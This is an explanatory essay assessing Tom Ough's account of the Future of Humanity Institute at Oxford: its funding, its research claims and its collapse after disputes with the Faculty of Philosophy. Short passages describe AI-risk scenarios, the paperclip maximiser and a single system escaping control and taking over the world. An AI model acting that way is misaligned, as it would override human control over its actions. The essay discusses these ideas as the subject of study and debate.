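# Tom Ough's Asterisk essay on the Future of Humanity Institute

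## The essay, its sources and the institute it describes

The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) was a research group at the University of Oxford that studied large questions about humanity's prospects, such as what might wipe out the species, what new technology might turn it into, and how far a civilisation could go. The Swedish philosopher Nick Bostrom founded it in 2005 and directed it until the university closed it on 16 April 2024. That November, the journalist Tom Ough published an account of its history and closure, *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, in the eighth issue of Asterisk, a quarterly magazine from the San Francisco Bay Area.

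Ough asks why a university would shut such an influential institute, and how people now and their descendants should look back on it. He attributes the closure largely to a long quarrel between FHI and Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, which housed the institute and controlled its hiring, contracts and grants.

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of permanently losing most of humanity's long-term potential. In the essay's subtitle, Asterisk credits FHI with giving the world this concept. That slightly overstates FHI's role, since Bostrom's first paper on the subject came out in 2002, three years before the institute opened. FHI's own historian, Anders Sandberg (2024), claims more modestly in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* that FHI pioneered the systematic study of a threat that others had considered before.

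Transhumanism is enthusiasm for using technology to change human biology radically, above all to lengthen life. Bostrom came from transhumanist circles and co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to measure how much good an action does and to do the most good possible. Toby Ord, a philosopher at FHI, was one of its founders. Longtermism, the view that protecting and improving the long-run future is a key moral priority of our time, connects the movement to the institute. If the future could hold vastly more people than the present, even a small cut in existential risk may do more good than almost anything else a donor could fund. Effective altruists who accepted this argument, some of them very wealthy, had a reason to fund FHI.

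### How FHI began

Ough starts in 1989, when a teenage Niklas Boström (he later anglicised the name) took a library book of 19th-century German philosophy to a forest clearing and came away determined to spend his life studying. He left school to sit his exams from home, took a first degree in philosophy, mathematics, logic and artificial intelligence at Gothenburg, then did postgraduate work in philosophy, physics and computational neuroscience. He then joined Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy on a postdoctoral fellowship.

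James Martin, an Oxford graduate who had grown rich writing, lecturing and consulting on information technology, provided the money for an institute. Julian Savulescu, another young philosopher interested in human enhancement, told Bostrom that Martin was planning to fund research on the future at Oxford. Bostrom then made his case to the university's development office.

According to FHI lore, Bostrom won Martin over when they sat next to each other at one of Oxford's dinners for big donors. Ough presents this as lore and says that the details are hazy. He is more cautious still in a longer, revised version of the essay, published as a chapter of his book *The Anti-Catastrophe League* (2025). In it, Bostrom stresses that there was no single turning point, and Ough adds in a footnote that Bostrom no longer remembers which dinner happened when. Martin died in 2013, so only a second-hand anecdote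 remains. Yet some twenty-five pages later in the same chapter, Ough states as fact that Bostrom sat next to Martin at dinner. The account of the approach to the development office is less dramatic but probably safer to believe.

The size of the gift needs correcting too. Ough puts it at over £70 million and calls it the largest benefaction Oxford had received up to then. The Oxford Martin School, in *Dr James Martin*, also calls it the largest, but reports from the time give a smaller sum. Guinnessy (2005), in *Oxford tackles the future*, gives £60 million, or $100 million. The Independent's *Computer pioneer gives Oxford £60m to solve the world's biggest problems* also gives £60 million, and describes it as an endowment that would yield about £3 million a year. The difference seems to come from exchange rates. By 2009, after the pound had fallen, the news site edie converted the same $100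 million to £71 million.

FHI received very little of Martin's money, which went to a new interdisciplinary body, the James Martin 21st Century School (now the Oxford Martin School). FHI was one of several institutes in the School. By Sandberg's figures, the School gave FHI £1.3 million between 2006 and 2012. That is around £200,000 a year, perhaps a fifteenth of what the endowment was meant to earn each year.

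FHI's first grant was for three years, and its admirers like to point out how far it outlived that term. *New Oxford research centre to tackle the world's greatest problems*, a notice on the European Union's research information service, CORDIS, reports that all but one of the School's institutes started on three-year funding. The term therefore doesn't suggest that Oxford had doubts about FHI in particular. The School also kept funding FHI after the first grant. According to its page *The Future of Humanity Institute*, direct funding ended in 2012, but Sandberg counts a further £1.2 million up to 2014 through a programme on future technology, and attributes 60% of FHI's income from 2005 to 2016 to the School.

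The seed money covered a few salaries, and Bostrom hired three researchers. He told Ough he was looking for brainpower and a willingness to work where no clear method yet existed. Ough names one of them, Sandberg, a Swede with a doctorate in computational neuroscience who, like Bostrom, belonged to an online community of transhumanists called the Extropians. Sandberg started work in January 2006 and was still there when the university closed the institute.

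### Who speaks in the essay

Seven people appear to have talked to Ough on the record about FHI, all of whom had worked there. Bostrom and Sandberg were there from the early days to the end. Niel Bowerman was assistant director from 2015 to 2017. Tanya Singh held senior operations posts for five years and left in June 2022. Owen Cotton-Barratt, a mathematician, led a programme for young researchers until he resigned in August 2021. He also let Ough read his resignation letter, one of the few internal documents the account draws on. Jan Kulveit, at FHI from 2018 to 2023, led a project that forecast the spread of COVID-19. The essay recounts his experience, but only the 2025 chapter quotes him. Lewis Hammond, an AI researcher, joined in 2019 and was at his desk when he learned of the closure.

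Other sources are anonymous. A former colleague marvels at Bostrom's mind, and a former member of staff says he respects rules. An alumnus criticises one of his public statements. A former employee of the Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity that later shared a building with FHI, suspects the university of a grudge. An academic from a different Oxford department had the impression that the philosophers did not think much of FHI. Ough attributes several important claims only to "FHI staff", including that relations worsened after a new Faculty chair, Chris Timpson, arrived in 2018.

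Two more named voices come from published writing. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who used to run FHI's administration, had criticised the institute's dealings with the university in a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site. Fin Moorhouse, a former research scholar, had written a retrospective, and Ough uses it for a list of ideas that FHI staff helped to develop. (By the time of the 2025 chapter Moorhouse had become an interviewee as well.)

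The essay contains almost nothing from the Faculty's side. Timpson chose not to comment, and the university answered Ough's detailed questions with the general statement it had already put out about the closure. The essay quotes no member of the Faculty by name, and the closest it comes to a Faculty view is a passage in which Bostrom mimics how philosophers think about hiring. This gap is hardly Ough's fault, but it limits what the essay can establish. The essay is good evidence of what people at FHI experienced and believed, but what it says about the Faculty's aims and motives is mostly hearsay from the side that lost.

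Much of the testimony against FHI comes from its own people. Cotton-Barratt, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Sandberg all had reasons to defend the institute, but each faulted how it handled the university. That makes their criticism of FHI more credible than their complaints about Oxford, which anyone in their position might have made.

Sandberg's criticism appears in the Final Report, the history of FHI that he released when it closed. He describes it as an oral history from some of the members and warns that it is neither unbiased nor complete. He took comments from colleagues but wrote from his own perspective. Most of the report is about research, with the most space given to existential risk and AI, and the final years get two pages. It is still the best source for budgets and staff numbers. It is not an independent check on the essay, because Ough interviewed Sandberg and borrowed freely from the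 report, so where the two accounts agree, Sandberg is often the only source. For example, the essay's picture of FHI as a greenhouse for young fields comes from the report, as does the joke that one "Oxford" is the work of reading and writing 308 emails.

### Ough, Asterisk and the magazine's funders

Ough's author's note in Asterisk describes him as a journalist and researcher who was writing a book about efforts to deal with catastrophic risks. In the 2025 chapter, he says he had visited FHI as a young newspaper reporter, and he makes fun of how breathless his article was. He visited in the same year as the writer of a New Yorker profile of Bostrom, which makes it 2015. The essay does not mention the visit, but Ough's affection for the institute is plain from the first paragraphs, which describe Bostrom as a "visionary" and his staff as "polymaths and eccentrics".

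The magazine was also close to its subject. Its editor, Clara Collier, introduced it on the Effective Altruism Forum as a journal of ideas from in and around that community. A nonprofit, Obelus, Inc., publishes Asterisk, which lists its funding sources as donors, subscriptions and a grant from Coefficient Giving. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is the body through which the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, give away much of their fortune.

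Open Philanthropy has paid for a good deal of Asterisk, through three grants totaling $2.8 million. It gave $730,000 in January 2022 to incubate and launch the magazine, followed by $937,231 (Open Philanthropy, 2023). *Obelus — Asterisk* (Open Philanthropy, 2024) records a third grant of $1,134,769 in May 2024, a month after FHI closed and six months before the essay came out.

Open Philanthropy was also FHI's biggest donor, as Ough says in the essay. Sandberg lists grants of £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018. The funder even has a small part in the plot, because FHI asked it to press the university's vice-chancellor for more autonomy. Asterisk now promises to disclose its relationship with funders in any story that mentions them. The text of the essay has no such disclosure, in the body, the footnotes or the author's note. (The promise is on the magazine's current page, and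 may be newer than the essay.)

The link to a donor probably shouldn't worry a reader very much. Ough reports that the approach to the vice-chancellor was badly received, which one would not write to flatter a donor, and he gives substantial space to Bostrom's failings as a manager. The link matters more for what the magazine and its readers were likely to take for granted, in particular that FHI's work was valuable and its closure a loss.

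FHI's side of the dispute evidently regards Ough's account as fair. The Future of Humanity Institute's memorial website links to both the essay and the chapter among its resources, and Bostrom's personal site hosts the chapter with Ough's permission. Neither fact means that Bostrom had a hand in the text.

### What the 2025 chapter changes

The chapter, "The Misfit Prodigy", takes its title from a poem Bostrom wrote about FHI. It keeps the essay's structure and many of its sentences, and adds domestic detail and more about Ough himself. The most important addition is criticism of FHI's ideas, which the essay barely contains. Carla Cremer, a former research scholar at FHI, told Ough that much of the institute's research was of low quality and perhaps even harmful to the understanding of global risk. She also calls Bostrom's leadership autocratic. Seth Baum, of the think tank Global Catastrophic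 Risk Institute, thinks one of FHI's best-known AI scenarios, in which a single system escapes control and takes over the world, is out of date, though he respects the scholarship behind it.

The chapter is more balanced than the essay on whether FHI's work was any good, but not on the quarrel with Oxford, because Ough still has nobody from the Faculty willing to defend it. He did soften one sentence. In the essay, he writes that every former member of staff he spoke to believed the university's restrictions on hiring and fundraising were designed to throttle FHI's work; in the chapter, he attributes this belief to "FHI staff".

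The chapter also corrects some details. The essay says Bostrom formulated the simulation hypothesis, the idea that we may be living in a computer simulation run by humanity's descendants, in Philosophical Quarterly in 2001. The chapter gives the correct publication year, 2003. The essay puts Bostrom's arrival in Oxford no later than 2001, and the chapter changes this to "by 2003". The chapter also describes the "seventeen-year-old" in the forest clearing only as a teenager. Bostrom was born in March 1973, so he was at most sixteen in 1989.

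Both versions also wrongly date the fall of Sam Bankman-Fried, a cryptocurrency billionaire whose planned donations had raised hopes at FHI, to October 2022. His exchange, FTX, collapsed in November and filed for bankruptcy on the 11th. The chapter adds a new error by putting seventeen years, rather than about twenty-seven, between an email Bostrom sent in 1996 and its rediscovery shortly before January 2023.

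None of these mistakes affects the explanation of why FHI closed. The error about FTX is only a month, and the restrictions on FHI had begun two years earlier. The mistakes do suggest that Ough's dates are worth checking wherever the order of events matters. The two most important dates, 2020 for the start of the restrictions and 16 April 2024 for the closure, match those on FHI's memorial site.

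## How the institute worked and what it produced

Ough never sets out a formal defence of the way Bostrom ran FHI, but the essay implies one:

1. Questions without an established method need unusual people.
2. Such people do their best work when they don't have to teach, meet publication targets or deal with paperwork.
3. FHI freed its staff from these duties.
4. FHI therefore produced ideas that ordinary university departments did not.

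There is good evidence that FHI protected its researchers, but it is much harder to show that this protection explains their ideas. Some of the achievements described in the essay also belong largely to other institutions.

### How FHI protected its researchers

Bostrom told Ough that he thought of his staff as jewels and wanted to build a setting that would let them shine with as few distractions as possible. Nobody had to teach, and the pressure to publish in academic journals eased over time. Operations staff took on the university's paperwork. Sandberg says that FHI held very few planning meetings. Most meetings were for discussing ideas or presenting research, often informally.

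From about 2011, much of this talk took place in a room lined with whiteboards in Littlegate House, FHI's cramped office building in Oxford. Staff used the whiteboards to sketch how an interstellar war might go, or what music would be like in a world with more than one dimension of time. One researcher was briefly overjoyed because he thought he had solved AI safety. Ough adds in the 2025 chapter that people left the more interesting notes up for days or weeks, especially when several people had worked on the problem together.

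Bostrom kept to himself more than anyone else at FHI. He arrived in the afternoon, made a vegetable smoothie in the kitchen, where staff could talk to him, and then worked alone into the small hours. His wife and young son lived in Montreal, so the late hours also helped him stay in touch with them. Singh, who was his assistant for part of her five years at FHI, knocked on his door only seven or eight times, and would find him sitting almost motionless. A group once walked into the whiteboard room, found him deep in thought, and quietly left. Ough calls FHI's protection of its staff a "carapace" and Bostrom's seclusion a second one inside it. His seclusion hurt his relations with the Faculty, which he neglected.

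FHI also tried not to stay in any field for too long. It looked for neglected topics, showed that progress was possible, attracted good people and then handed the topic on. Its first major project, from 2006 to 2008, was an EU-funded study of the ethics of human enhancement. By about 2010 the debate had settled into fixed positions, and catastrophic risks and AI looked more important, so most of FHI's researchers moved on. Similarly, its AI governance work began as a new programme in 2017 and left to become an independent centre in 2021, though trouble with the Faculty hastened the move.

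The protection did not extend to job security. FHI gave people contracts of two or three years and, by Sandberg's rough estimate, offered extensions to about 30% of them. He argues that because the university made it almost impossible to dismiss anyone, short contracts let FHI take a chance on people who might not work out. That is reasonable, but it conflicts somewhat with the idea of freeing people from pressure, since someone with a slow, difficult question had only two or three years to show progress. The short contracts also make it hard to tell how much of FHI's success came from shielding its staff and how much from trying out many clever people and keeping about a third of them.

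FHI did some of its best-known work with little protection from academic and financial pressures. In the early years, its few researchers felt they had to write papers that other academics would recognise, and they sometimes took on less relevant research to pay the bills. Even so, by Sandberg's count, FHI produced 40 journal papers, 43 other articles and book chapters, and five books between November 2005 and July 2007.

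Ough places one of these distractions, research on insurance for the reinsurance company Amlin, in FHI's "early days". But Sandberg dates Amlin's £0.9 million to 2013–2016. FHI was therefore still doing paid work that he considers a poor fit while Bostrom was finishing *Superintelligence*, his 2014 book about the dangers of advanced AI. Large, unrestricted grants came only later, and the institute reached its peak of around 40 staff just before the pandemic. Bostrom had also published his papers on astronomical waste and the simulation argument before FHI existed. (He held a postdoctoral fellowship for at least some of this period, which is also a fairly sheltered position.)

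The order of events suggests that the people mattered more than the protection from constraints. An FHI member quoted by Sandberg largely agrees, attributing the institute's success to rare people and a particular intellectual culture, and saying that such protection could help once those were in place.

The essay's argument seems strongest for work that crossed disciplines. In 2018 Sandberg, the neuroscientist, Ord, the philosopher, and Eric Drexler, an engineer, wrote a paper on the Fermi paradox. A philosophy department probably wouldn't have asked three people to work on this. The paradox is that the universe is enormous, yet we see no sign of anyone else in it. They argued that we know so little about how easily life and intelligence arise that a very empty universe is hard to rule out, even on optimistic assumptions.

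Less pressure to publish also had a drawback. In 2019, FHI staff listed threats to the institute in a shared document and voted on them. According to a footnote in Ough's chapter, one entry was that too much research stayed in private Google Docs and so had little wider effect. It got ten votes, while the most popular entry got fifteen.

### Checking the claims of influence

*Superintelligence* is FHI's clearest success, and Bostrom wrote it there. He began a book on existential risk in 2009, and the chapter on AI outgrew the rest. An FHI study group discussed the work in progress, and attendees of an FHI conference in January 2011 received an early draft. The case for worrying about AI rests largely on two claims that Sandberg says FHI helped to formalise: high intelligence does not guarantee good behaviour, and dangerous behaviour is likely unless designers prevent it. Bostrom had illustrated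 the problem in 2003, before FHI was founded, with a machine that is told to increase a paperclip factory's output and ends up converting the Earth, then parts of space, into paperclip factories.

The book became a bestseller. Elon Musk and Bill Gates praised it, and Musk soon gave FHI money. Sam Altman, who later led OpenAI, called it the best thing he had seen on the risks of AI. This praise shows that influential people had read the book, but not that they acted differently because of it.

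Ough's claim about Jan Leike needs more care. He writes that "after a period at FHI" Leike helped to create reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method behind every major language model. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program tries things out and a formula written in advance scores the results. For many tasks nobody knows how to write the formula. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, had the program learn the score from people instead. A person watches two clips of the program's behaviour, each a second or two long, and picks the better one. A second program, the reward model, learns to predict these choices by giving each clip a total score $R$, so that the chance of a person preferring clip A to clip B is

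$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{R(A)}}{e^{R(A)} + e^{R(B)}}$$

If A scores one point more than B, for example, the model predicts that people will choose A about 73% of the time. The first program then trains to get high scores from the reward model, people compare clips of its new behaviour, and the cycle repeats. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips, which would be hard to define with a formula, from 900 comparisons that people made in under an hour.

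None of this happened at FHI. Leike held a six-month fellowship there, then joined DeepMind to work on empirical AI safety, according to MDWiki's *Jan Leike*, a copy of a Wikipedia biography. The 2017 paper lists Leike at DeepMind, Christiano at OpenAI and no author at FHI. MATS's *Jan Leike*, a profile from a training programme for AI safety researchers, also says he prototyped the method at DeepMind. He spent four years there on this and related work before moving to OpenAI in early 2021, as the podcast host Filan (2023) recounts in *Superalignment with Jan Leike*.

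In 2017, Christiano and colleagues said that their method followed the same basic approach as papers from 2012 and 2014, and that their main contribution was to make it work with modern systems on much harder tasks.

FHI has some connection to the paper. Christiano and colleagues cite *Superintelligence* as one of three sources for the worry that a system's objectives may not match our values. They thank Owain Evans, an AI researcher at FHI, for reading a draft, and cite a 2016 workshop paper by Leike, Evans and two others. Leike was also a research associate of FHI while working at DeepMind, according to the introduction to an interview, *Jan Leike on how to become a machine learning alignment researcher*. But calling the method FHI's would overstate these links, and Sandberg doesn't do so. He lists other FHI papers from 2017 on keeping a human involved in a machine's training, which better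 support Ough's statement that FHI was early to do empirical work on the problem.

In the 2025 chapter, Ough adds Paul Christiano's name to Leike's. This improves the credit, because Christiano is the paper's first author and led the research, according to METR's *Paul Christiano*, a profile from an organisation that tests AI models. But the new sentence also says that both men did this after a period at FHI. According to Filan (2021), Christiano went from his doctorate to OpenAI in 2017, and Filan mentions FHI only in saying that Christiano was a research associate there in 2021. He may have had an earlier association with FHI, but Ough doesn't describe one.

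FHI has a better claim to TruthfulQA, a test of whether language models repeat common falsehoods. Ough says that Evans made it with two research scholars, but the paper lists only one of them, Stephanie Lin, at Oxford with Evans. It lists the other, Jacob Hilton, at OpenAI. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) contains 817 questions that some people would get wrong because of a popular misconception, such as what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot. GPT-3, a leading model of the time, answered that you might develop arthritis. The best model answered 58% of the questions truthfully. The human figure was 94%, though it came from one person who answered 250 of them.

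Larger models generally did worse. Lin and colleagues argued that a model trained to imitate human writing gets better at imitating human mistakes as it grows. To check whether the wording of the questions was responsible, they turned each question into ordinary trivia by changing one to three words. The larger models did better on these versions.

The test counts an answer as truthful if it contains nothing false, so a model that answered "No comment" every time would get a perfect score for truthfulness. The best model's answers were both true and informative only 21% of the time. Lin and colleagues warn that a good score on short general-knowledge questions doesn't show that a model will be truthful in a specialised field or a long conversation.

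Ough says in both versions that major developers still use the benchmark. His only reference for this, in the 2025 chapter, is the May 2022 version of the benchmark paper, which can't show what developers were doing three years later. A high score probably means less now, because the questions and reference answers have been public since 2021 and newer models may have been trained on them.

Ough's claim about AI Impacts, a project that collects experts' views on the future of AI, is weaker. He says Katja Grace began the project that became AI Impacts "with Evans and others". His reference in the chapter is the project's home page from December 2014. Grace and Evans certainly worked with three other researchers on a survey of AI experts, but Sandberg dates it to 2017, when AI Impacts had been running for over two years. Ough may have confused the survey with the project. Sandberg counts the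 survey as FHI work but does not list AI Impacts among the organisations that FHI produced.

FHI's claim to have pioneered such surveys is stronger, since Sandberg and Bostrom published one in 2011. Sandberg says the experts mostly disagreed, and he sees good reason to doubt their forecasts even when averaged.

The essay also credits FHI's staff, at least in part, with several concepts. Two of them came from papers written at the institute. One is the information hazard, which is true information that could do harm if it spread, such as a recipe for making a virus more contagious. Bostrom published a classification of these hazards in 2011, and FHI's biosecurity researchers later applied the idea to biotechnology.

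The unilateralist's curse, from a 2016 paper by Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Sandberg, is about what happens when any one member of a group can act for everyone. Suppose that ten laboratories each know the recipe, that publishing it would do more harm than good, and that each laboratory has a 5% chance of wrongly concluding the opposite. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one publishes is

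$$1 - (1 - 0.05)^{10} \approx 0.40$$

With fifty laboratories it is about 92%. Nobody has to be malicious or even unusually careless. The remedy in the paper is for each laboratory to give weight to what the others think, or preferably for all of them to set up some way of deciding together. (Real laboratories read the same journals and talk to each other, so their mistakes won't be fully independent, and the true figures would differ.)

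Sandberg is less careful than Ough about where concepts came from. His list of ideas "originally invented at FHI" includes astronomical waste, which he traces elsewhere in the report to a paper that predates FHI. It also includes exploratory engineering, the use of known physics to work out what future machines could do. He credits this to Drexler, whom he describes as a pioneer of the method who joined FHI in 2011.

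### Objections, and a world without FHI

Cremer told Ough that much of FHI's research was poor, and also thinks the institute approached risk in the wrong way. FHI tended to treat existential risks such as AI, pandemics and climate change separately. Cremer would rather ask how much risk there is in the whole system, and which people, institutions and incentives are raising it. Ough gives the example of factory farming, which makes outbreaks more likely. People worried about pandemics invest in better protective equipment, but the farms continue because a few people profit from them while everyone bears the risk.

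According to Ough, FHI usually replied that looking for deeper causes is worthwhile but unlikely to bring quick results, especially for a small institute. This is a fair point about priorities, but an odd one from an institute that took pride in its patience. FHI also did some of the work that Cremer wanted. In a 2016 paper, Stuart Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled how a winner-takes-all race could push AI developers to neglect safety, a problem of incentives rather than of any particular machine.

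FHI didn't address the quality of its research in its reply. Cremer names no bad papers in the chapter, so the charge is hard to assess. FHI's output was certainly uneven in form, with many technical reports and web pages alongside articles in good journals. It included a 2021 study in Science that examined which government measures had slowed COVID-19. Sandberg calls this one of the ten most widely referenced papers in the journal's history. That can hardly be true of scholarly citations, though it might be true of attention in the news and online.

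Baum criticised the paperclip story's forecast of a single runaway system. He told Ough that AI seemed to be heading towards many systems instead. But he thought it a little harsh to call the forecast a mistake, since Bostrom was writing before there was much AI to observe, and he said AI might still develop in a way that made the forecast look right again.

As of late 2026, Baum is right about the number of systems, since several companies have strong models and none is far ahead of the others. But the old picture also included machines pursuing goals over long periods without supervision, and the technology has moved closer to that. Models now work as agents, sometimes in large teams, on tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Bostrom's argument was also about machines far more capable than people, so the current variety of weaker systems doesn't refute it.

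Drexler criticized the single-agent picture from within FHI. In a 2019 report, he argued that many narrower AI services could provide most of the benefits of superintelligence without a system that has its own goals. Sandberg wrote in 2024 that the report had anticipated much of what happened with language models. The rise of agents since then makes the report look less prescient, though companies still sell AI as a service.

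Ough also raises a more troubling possibility, that *Superintelligence* encouraged people to build the thing it warned about. Altman and other chief executives might have been less alert to the power of advanced AI if Bostrom had described it less vividly. The timing makes this possible in Altman's case, since he praised the book in February 2015 and OpenAI began that December. But the book came too late to prompt DeepMind's founding. The company already existed in January 2011, when its co-founder Demis Hassabis spoke at FHI's conference and the book was still a draft. Ough has no testimony from Altman about how the book affected his plans, so its influence on them remains a suspicion.

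Bostrom told Ough that it was too early to say whether FHI had been good or bad for the world, because reactions set off counter-reactions and nobody can predict the end result. He was confident only that FHI had helped people think about these questions sooner, which is a benefit if thinking about them is better than not.

Ough thinks that without FHI, people would still have invented AI governance and eventually asked whether a computer could have feelings, but fewer would have had the right expertise, and they would have been slower to notice the dangers of AI. This seems about right. Eliezer Yudkowsky was already writing about superintelligent machines outside the universities, and Sandberg says that FHI's associates often did most of the work of building a field while FHI gave them a stable place to meet. Leike's career also fits, since he spent six months at FHI and the method came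 from elsewhere.

It is hard to say how much slower the world would have been, and neither Ough nor Sandberg gives an estimate. Even a head start of several years might not help much if *Superintelligence* sped up the people building AI as much as the people trying to make it safe.

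## Why relations with the Faculty of Philosophy broke down

In late 2020 FHI lost its freedom to hire staff and raise money. The freeze shocked its staff and lasted until FHI closed, apart from occasional exceptions that FHI negotiated. Ough attributes the freeze to the university, while Sandberg attributes it to the Faculty. Both may be right, since the Faculty is part of the university.

Ough's essay contains three explanations for the breakdown. The Faculty may have obstructed FHI on purpose, FHI may have handled the Faculty badly, or the two may have valued such different things that they were likely to fall out. All three seem partly true, but FHI's staff are more confident that the Faculty obstructed them deliberately than the evidence justifies.

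### Did the Faculty obstruct FHI on purpose?

The staff seem to have reasoned, roughly, that the Faculty controlled everything FHI needed to grow and kept adding rules and delays that served no purpose they could see, so it must have been trying to hold FHI back. Every former staff member Ough interviewed for the essay believed the freeze was meant to do this. Bostrom told him that by 2019 or 2020 new rules and procedures were throwing "sand into the gears", and that he wished he had closed FHI himself at that point.

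The most famous evidence is the 308 emails it took to get a small grant into FHI's account within the Faculty, after the funder and the university had already approved it. Carrick Flynn, who wrote them, came to FHI with a law degree from Yale, volunteered for the lowliest office jobs and stayed for three and a half years. In the Effective Altruism Forum's discussion of Sandberg's report, Flynn confirmed that the number was not exaggerated.

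Kulveit describes a case with higher stakes. During the first wave of COVID-19, FHI researchers set up a forecasting project that advised officials from several governments and had 10,000 users a day. Kulveit wanted to extend it to medium-range forecasts for the whole world, which might have warned of a second wave. A philanthropic funder offered the money. The university found the grant too difficult to accept, partly because it would have paid for outside software engineers, and the expansion never happened.

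FHI also had trouble hiring. Sandberg says it was nearly impossible to appoint a senior person whose home discipline belonged to another faculty, and that the rules sometimes blocked candidates without a conventional academic background. A former member of Bostrom's team told Ough that FHI once lost a new recruit because the Faculty was too slow (*The Misfit Prodigy*, 2025).

Everything in these stories would also have happened if the Faculty had merely been slow. Kulveit doesn't allege malice. He told Ough that a crisis and an academic grant office work on different timescales, and he worried that the same would be true of other risks FHI studied. The decision on his grant probably came before the freeze, since the forecasts were meant to warn of a second wave, which reached Britain that autumn.

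The freeze is better evidence because it must have been deliberate. The staff were right about it in one sense, since a ban on recruiting and fundraising can hardly be for anything except limiting growth. But the Faculty could have wanted that out of spite, because it didn't trust FHI's managers, or because it couldn't administer any more people. One former employee wondered about jealousy, but that is a guess. The chair of the Faculty declined to comment, so the only accounts of its motives come from people the freeze affected.

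There are also signs that the process was more deliberate than the staff's account suggests. A researcher who joined FHI in October 2021 wrote on the forum that the Faculty held a formal review of the institute in early 2022, though he never learned the outcome. In another forum thread, *FHI has shut down yesterday*, someone consulted for a review of FHI's position at Oxford says that relations were already highly dysfunctional at that point, before the controversy over Bostrom's 1996 email. A hostile faculty might also hold a review, but holding one suggests that somebody thought there was a problem to examine.

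### How FHI treated the Faculty

FHI annoyed the Faculty in many small ways that wouldn't matter much in a friendly relationship. Staff got into trouble for using Gmail instead of Outlook and for travelling without risk assessments. Once FHI bought a SIM card for a guest and forgot to cancel it, which left the Faculty paying the monthly charges.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh thinks FHI's relationship with the Faculty could have been friendly. When he arrived in 2011 to run FHI's administration, his colleagues regarded the Faculty's head of administration, a man he remembers as Tom, as a petty tyrant who thwarted everything they tried to do. Ó hÉigeartaigh got to know him, and they began meeting monthly to go through FHI's plans. Nearly everything turned out to be possible, though sometimes FHI had to follow a procedure it had been ignoring or tell someone who needed to know. Its failure to do this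 had been giving Tom a great deal of extra work. After that, Tom regularly worked overtime to help FHI meet deadlines. One Easter Monday he helped sort out a visa problem for a researcher's wife who was stuck at an airport.

This is probably the most informative anecdote about the dispute, because someone changed one thing and saw the result. If the Faculty had been set on thwarting FHI in 2011, a monthly meeting shouldn't have helped so much. But the anecdote is one person's memory of dealing with one administrator, nine years before the freeze, and it reflects well on the person telling it. Ó hÉigeartaigh himself expects that by FHI's later years the bad feeling was too entrenched for this approach to work.

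Ó hÉigeartaigh complains that FHI's defenders confuse intellectual independence with the separate matters of following the host's procedures and staying on good terms with its administrators. FHI had to protect its independence, and he credits Bostrom with making real sacrifices to do so. But most of the battles with the Faculty had little to do with ideas. He says Bostrom was stubborn about an enormous range of things, down to fonts and expensive cups, and treated many of them as fights to win. This used up staff time and goodwill that FHI needed for more important issues. Ó hÉigeartaigh advises institutes that are strange in one respect to try to be easy to work with in others. He expected Bostrom's "garden variety incompetence" in managing the relationship to prove the biggest single cause of FHI's end.

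Oliver Habryka, who runs the discussion site LessWrong, objected that FHI had stayed independent longer than any comparable institute he could think of. He argued that a director under that kind of pressure will make visible mistakes, and that FHI's record should count as a success. Ó hÉigeartaigh partly agreed. He thought the same stubbornness lay behind both the independence and the trouble, and only wished Bostrom had applied it more selectively. It isn't clear that people can choose when to be stubborn, but an institute can give the job of dealing with the Faculty to somebody else, which is more or less what happened while Ó hÉigeartaigh was there. Habryka later spoke to other people from FHI and became more sympathetic to the view that its friends were telling a one-sided story.

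Criticism from inside FHI peaked in August 2021, when Owen Cotton-Barratt resigned. In a letter to Bostrom, shared with staff and some allies, he praised Bostrom's intellectual leadership but called him a bad delegator who communicated too little with his staff. He also wrote that Bostrom had put his own research ahead of relations with the university, and that this had harmed FHI. The researcher who joined that October quotes a resignation letter, evidently the same one, as blaming the freeze on an "unreasonably bad relationship with the faculty".

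Somebody other than Cotton-Barratt let the letter reach the Faculty. Bostrom told Ough that it was well-meaning but "a bit of a facepalm", the product of an effective altruist habit of extreme openness, and that it set FHI back administratively by about a year. That may be true, but the letter can't explain the freeze, which had begun months earlier. Ough doesn't record what Bostrom thought of the criticisms in the letter.

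Carla Cremer, a harsher critic, told Ough that Bostrom's "autocratic leadership" overrode the signs that something was wrong at FHI. She thinks stubbornness is good in a philosopher but bad in the head of an institute that has to navigate a deeply political landscape.

Sandberg's own list of failures is milder but names many of the same problems. He says FHI did not put enough effort into university politics to form a stable relationship with the Faculty. It also made several serious mistakes in its messages to other parts of the university because it misjudged how people there would take them. He thinks that as FHI grew, it "somewhat failed" to adapt its informal structure while keeping the ability to delegate.

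Sandberg gives no examples of the bad messages, but one could be FHI's attempt to win more autonomy by having Open Philanthropy approach the vice-chancellor. Open Philanthropy had made what was then the largest donation in the Faculty's history, so the request may have looked like pressure from a rich outsider who was bypassing the Faculty.

FHI also had some warning. An FHI veteran told Ough that many of the staff who contributed to the 2019 list of threats had suggested some version of administrative trouble, and that the specific suggestions included a hiring freeze. Yet Ough writes that the freeze came as a shock. Perhaps the timing shocked people, or perhaps nobody with the power to act on the list had taken it seriously.

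Flynn divides the blame differently from Ó hÉigeartaigh. He wrote that Oxford slowly killed FHI in a struggle that damaged the health, family lives and careers of its operations staff. But he also asked people to take Ó hÉigeartaigh's view seriously, and he compared managing relations with the Faculty to being caught between two belt grinders of different sizes, one of which was presumably FHI.

The two men were partly describing different periods. Ó hÉigeartaigh spent four years at FHI from 2011, when it was small. Flynn was there in 2017, when it was growing fast. They could both be right if FHI wasted the Faculty's goodwill early on and later staff had to work without it. Ó hÉigeartaigh also disliked FHI's praise for people who worked absurd hours, because he thought FHI should have fixed the problem that made the hours necessary. Flynn is grateful for those sacrifices but doesn't want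 anyone to repeat them.

### Different aims, and a great deal of money

Niel Bowerman told Ough that the Faculty valued peer-reviewed papers that appeared in prestigious journals and that other academics cited, while FHI valued "cool ideas that could improve the world". If he is right, FHI could do very well by its own standards while producing little that the Faculty valued.

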